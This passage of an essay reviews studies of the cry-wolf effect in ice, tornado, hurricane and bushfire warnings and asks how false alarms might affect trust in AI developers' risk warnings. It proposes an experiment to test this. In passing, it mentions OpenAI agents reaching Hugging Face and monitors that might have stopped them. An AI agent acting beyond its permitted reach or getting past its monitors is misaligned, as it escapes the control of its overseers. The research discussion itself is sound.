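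*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which students played managers who had to keep roads free of ice for 60 nights. LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014) gives the details. Each night the students could spend $1,000 of imaginary money on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Most received advice from a computer program, which recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing reached a set threshold. The best threshold was 20 per cent, because the salt cost a fifth of the penalty, but LeClerc varied the program's threshold between groups.

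| Program advises salt from | False-alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% chance | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% chance | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% chance | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares the students' choices with those of a group that received no advice. A score of 1 means the advice made no difference.

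Trust rose slightly as false alarms became less common, which is a cry-wolf effect. Students whose program gave the fewest false alarms said they trusted it most, but its advice had no overall influence on them, perhaps because it had missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Forecasters can therefore lose influence by warning too rarely as well as too often. Lim and colleagues cite another study in which missed tornadoes, like false alarms, reduced trust in the National Weather Service.

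Lim and colleagues also list LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment among those that found no cry-wolf effect, but LeClerc reports finding one. Both descriptions have some basis. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent made no significant difference among students who saw only the advice, but the group with the most false alarms did worse than the others on most measures.

### Tornadoes and hurricanes

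The strongest evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths comes from Simmons and Sutter (2009), who analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They estimated that when the local false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado would kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more. They also estimated that the harm from extra false alarms would roughly cancel the benefit of detecting more tornadoes, so the weather service could not reduce casualties by raising or lowering its threshold for issuing warnings.

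Simmons and Sutter allowed for differences such as each tornado's strength and how far ahead the warning came. But they counted casualties, not how many people took shelter, so areas with many false alarms may have been more dangerous for some other reason.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of severe weather about what they had done during it. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. By their estimate, each additional ten percentage points in the ratio reduced the odds of acting by about 18 per cent. If the same relationship held in the flood example, moving from the strict forecaster to the lenient one would cut the response rate from 80 to about 73 per cent, well above the 53 per cent at which the lenient forecaster loses the advantage.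 Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about their result, and applying it to floods adds further uncertainty.

Lim and colleagues surveyed over 4,000 adults in the south-eastern United States in 2016 and found that the actual false-alarm ratio in respondents' counties, which averaged about 87 per cent, did not predict whether they had acted on a warning. Respondents who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. Asked how they would react after a false alarm, 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, while 38 per cent said they would be more likely to second-guess them. These answers overlap, and they show what people expect to do, which may differ from what they would do.

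The survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Respondents' counties had received an average of about 13 tornado warnings in five years. A county with 11 false alarms out of 13 warnings would have a false alarm ratio of 85 per cent, and one with 12 would have a ratio of 92 per cent. A single tornado could therefore make two counties' ratios differ by this much, and residents would hardly notice the difference.

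Research on hurricanes has mostly found that false alarms have little effect on how people respond to later warnings. Trainor and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Dow and Cutter from 1998, in which false alarms did not significantly affect people's decisions to evacuate. According to LeClerc, 40 per cent of residents disobeyed mandatory evacuation orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008, even though officials warned of "certain death". But people have many reasons to stay at home, so this doesn't show that earlier false alarms were responsible.

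### Why the studies disagree

Laboratory participants see the result of every warning, often dozens of times in an hour, while residents may go months between warnings and never learn what happened a few miles away. The closest real-world equivalent may be Carnation, a town in Washington state where a siren meant to warn of a dam failure repeatedly sounded by mistake. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, one resident says she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, and the mayor describes driving to the evacuation site and finding that nobody else had come. This is a plausible example of the cry-wolf effect, but we can't tell from it how many people would have gone if there had been no false alarms.

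Another reason for the disagreement is that people don't know the actual false-alarm ratio. The residents Lim and colleagues surveyed put it at 39 per cent on average, less than half the true figure, and their guesses barely correlated with their own county's record. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a false alarm. Officially, a warning is false if the tornado strikes outside the area or period it covered, but a resident might consider a tornado in the next town a near miss rather than a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen as predicted, and 35 per cent described a warning issued without good reason.

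This makes Trainor and colleagues' main result harder to interpret. If residents barely notice how many warnings are false, distrust can't easily explain why they act less often in counties with more false alarms. Some other difference between the counties may explain the result, or people may learn from experience without being able to express it as a number.

Explaining why the event didn't occur may also matter. Trainor and colleagues note that no official channel told the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why. Mackie (2023) writes in *False Alarms and Near Misses* that people who understand the reason for a false alarm usually respond to the next warning as readily as before. That could explain why some false alarms weaken later responses more than others, but the tornado surveys did not compare people who had received an explanation with people who hadn't.

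The studies suggest that frequent, unexplained false alarms can weaken people's response to later warnings, but that the effect outside the laboratory is usually modest and sometimes undetectable. Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures are the main reason to take the effect seriously.

### What limits the damage

In LeClerc's experiment, stating the probability of freezing worked better than reducing false alarms. Among students whose program used the 20 per cent threshold, adding that probability to the advice raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost of a decision from $1,050 to $991.

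However, a stated probability can discourage sensible precautions against unlikely events. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, when the chance of freezing was about 17 to 23 per cent, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast, even though salting was already worthwhile. A developer that gives a 5 per cent chance of a disaster should therefore also explain why that is enough to justify acting.

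LeClerc suggests that forecasters could also say how much more likely than usual an event is. Such comparisons attract attention, but he notes that in medicine they can make people too cautious. An AI developer could truthfully say that a risk had risen tenfold if it rose from one in a million to one in 100,000.

Mackie recommends explaining false alarms and near misses, partly because the public confuses the two. With AI, the public can tell them apart only if developers publish what happened. If OpenAI's monitors had stopped its agents the day before they reached Hugging Face, nobody outside the company would have seen any harm. Earlier warnings about such agents would have looked like false alarms unless OpenAI had released the records.

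Developers rarely say when one of their warnings no longer applies. OpenAI came close when it released the full GPT-2 and reported no strong evidence of misuse. If Anthropic announced whether further tests had shown that Claude Opus 4 needed its stricter safeguards, it would be telling the public whether its warning was justified, which nobody does after tornado warnings.

### How far the findings apply to AI

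We can't use the percentages from tornado research to estimate how much credibility an AI company loses when a warning fails. AI developers issue far fewer warnings than the National Weather Service, and theirs are often about events years away, while anyone can check a tornado warning within hours. AI developers also have products to sell and regulations to influence, whereas the Weather Service sells nothing that depends on its warnings.

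Bushfires are a slightly better comparison because people hear about the danger long before it arrives. Mackie followed at-risk Australian communities through the 2011–12 fire season. Her thesis, *Warning fatigue*, found that fatigue had five parts: doubts about trust and credibility, too many warnings, false alarms, scepticism and helplessness. Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* reports that fatigue was highest at the start of the season and then declined, which the research linked to winter media reports about the coming fires. People can therefore tire of warnings before any could have proved false. Developers who repeat the same long-range warning in many interviews may have this effect even if the warning is correct.

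Commercial motives matter more. Exaggeration is an obvious explanation for a failed AI warning, whereas few people suspect a tornado forecaster of wanting to frighten them. Suppose people think a company is equally likely to be careful, with 40 per cent of its warnings coming true, or to exaggerate, with 10 per cent coming true. They should give its first warning a 25 per cent chance of coming true. After three independent false alarms, they should think it 77 per cent likely that the company exaggerates, and give its next warning about a 17 per cent chance.

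Some loss of trust is therefore reasonable. But discounting a warning is different from ignoring it, because a 17 per cent chance of serious harm may still justify a major precaution. People should also discount a warning less when outsiders can check the evidence, as British testers did with Claude Mythos.

People with a stake in the outcome raised alarms about technology long before AI. Mazur examined 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects such as fluoridation, the pesticide DDT and birth control pills. He considered who first raised each alarm, what biases its main backers had and how the media covered it. He argues that some features visible from the start help distinguish true warnings from false alarms. A similar study of AI warnings would be more useful than another tornado survey, but too few AI warnings have reached their deadlines for one yet.

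The finding most likely to apply to AI is that people have a poor idea of how often warnings prove false. In both tornado surveys, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict residents' estimates of it, even though official figures exist. Nobody keeps official figures for AI warnings, so impressions of the developers' record may be at least as unreliable, especially if they rest on one famous case such as GPT-2. The advice to explain false alarms probably applies too, but less strongly, because a company that says its own safeguards prevented the harm is praising itself. An independent investigator's explanation would be more credible.

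### Do earlier alarms lead people to dismiss AI warnings?

Commentators cite old alarms as reasons to doubt new ones, as Parmy Olson, John Thickstun and Gary Marcus did with GPT-2, but their remarks don't show that the 2019 warning caused their disbelief. Someone who already distrusts AI companies will look for an example, and GPT-2 is the best known. Some complaints about false alarms are also predictions about how other people will react. Mackie recounts that before Hurricane Sandy in 2012, a resident in its path worried that others would "tune out because of all the false alarms before", but this doesn't show that anyone did.

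David Sacks's criticism of Anthropic, the best known from an official, was about the company's motives, and he could have made it even if all its earlier warnings had come true. The export controls of June 2026 show that the US government still took the danger from Anthropic's models seriously, though earlier alarms may have made officials sceptical and delayed their response.

The public doesn't seem to have stopped worrying. Most Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the 2026 midterms, even though they had no visible effect in 2024. Nobody knows how many would have been concerned if the warnings about 2024 had proved correct.

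The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of an outbreak fell slightly after they learned the results of the Active Site laboratory trial, which is the closest thing to a measured change. That looks more like a sensible response to evidence than warning fatigue. It also reflects their view of the danger, not their willingness to listen to developers, and there was no comparison group that had not seen the results.

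As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether a failed AI warning weakens people's response to a later one. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign some participants to read about the GPT-2 warning and the lack of misuse that followed, and others to read something unrelated. Everyone would then see a new warning about AI-assisted hacking and decide whether to spend ten minutes securing their accounts. With about 390 people in each group, the experiment would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 50 per cent in the share who choose to do so. Researchers should record both what people do and how much they trust the warning, because trust and behaviour diverged in LeClerc's experiment.

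A third group could read the same account of GPT-2 plus an explanation of why criminals found the model of little use and how later models made AI-written spam common. If this group took the new warning more seriously than the group that didn't get the explanation, developers would have good reason to publish a similar explanation whenever one of their warnings fails.
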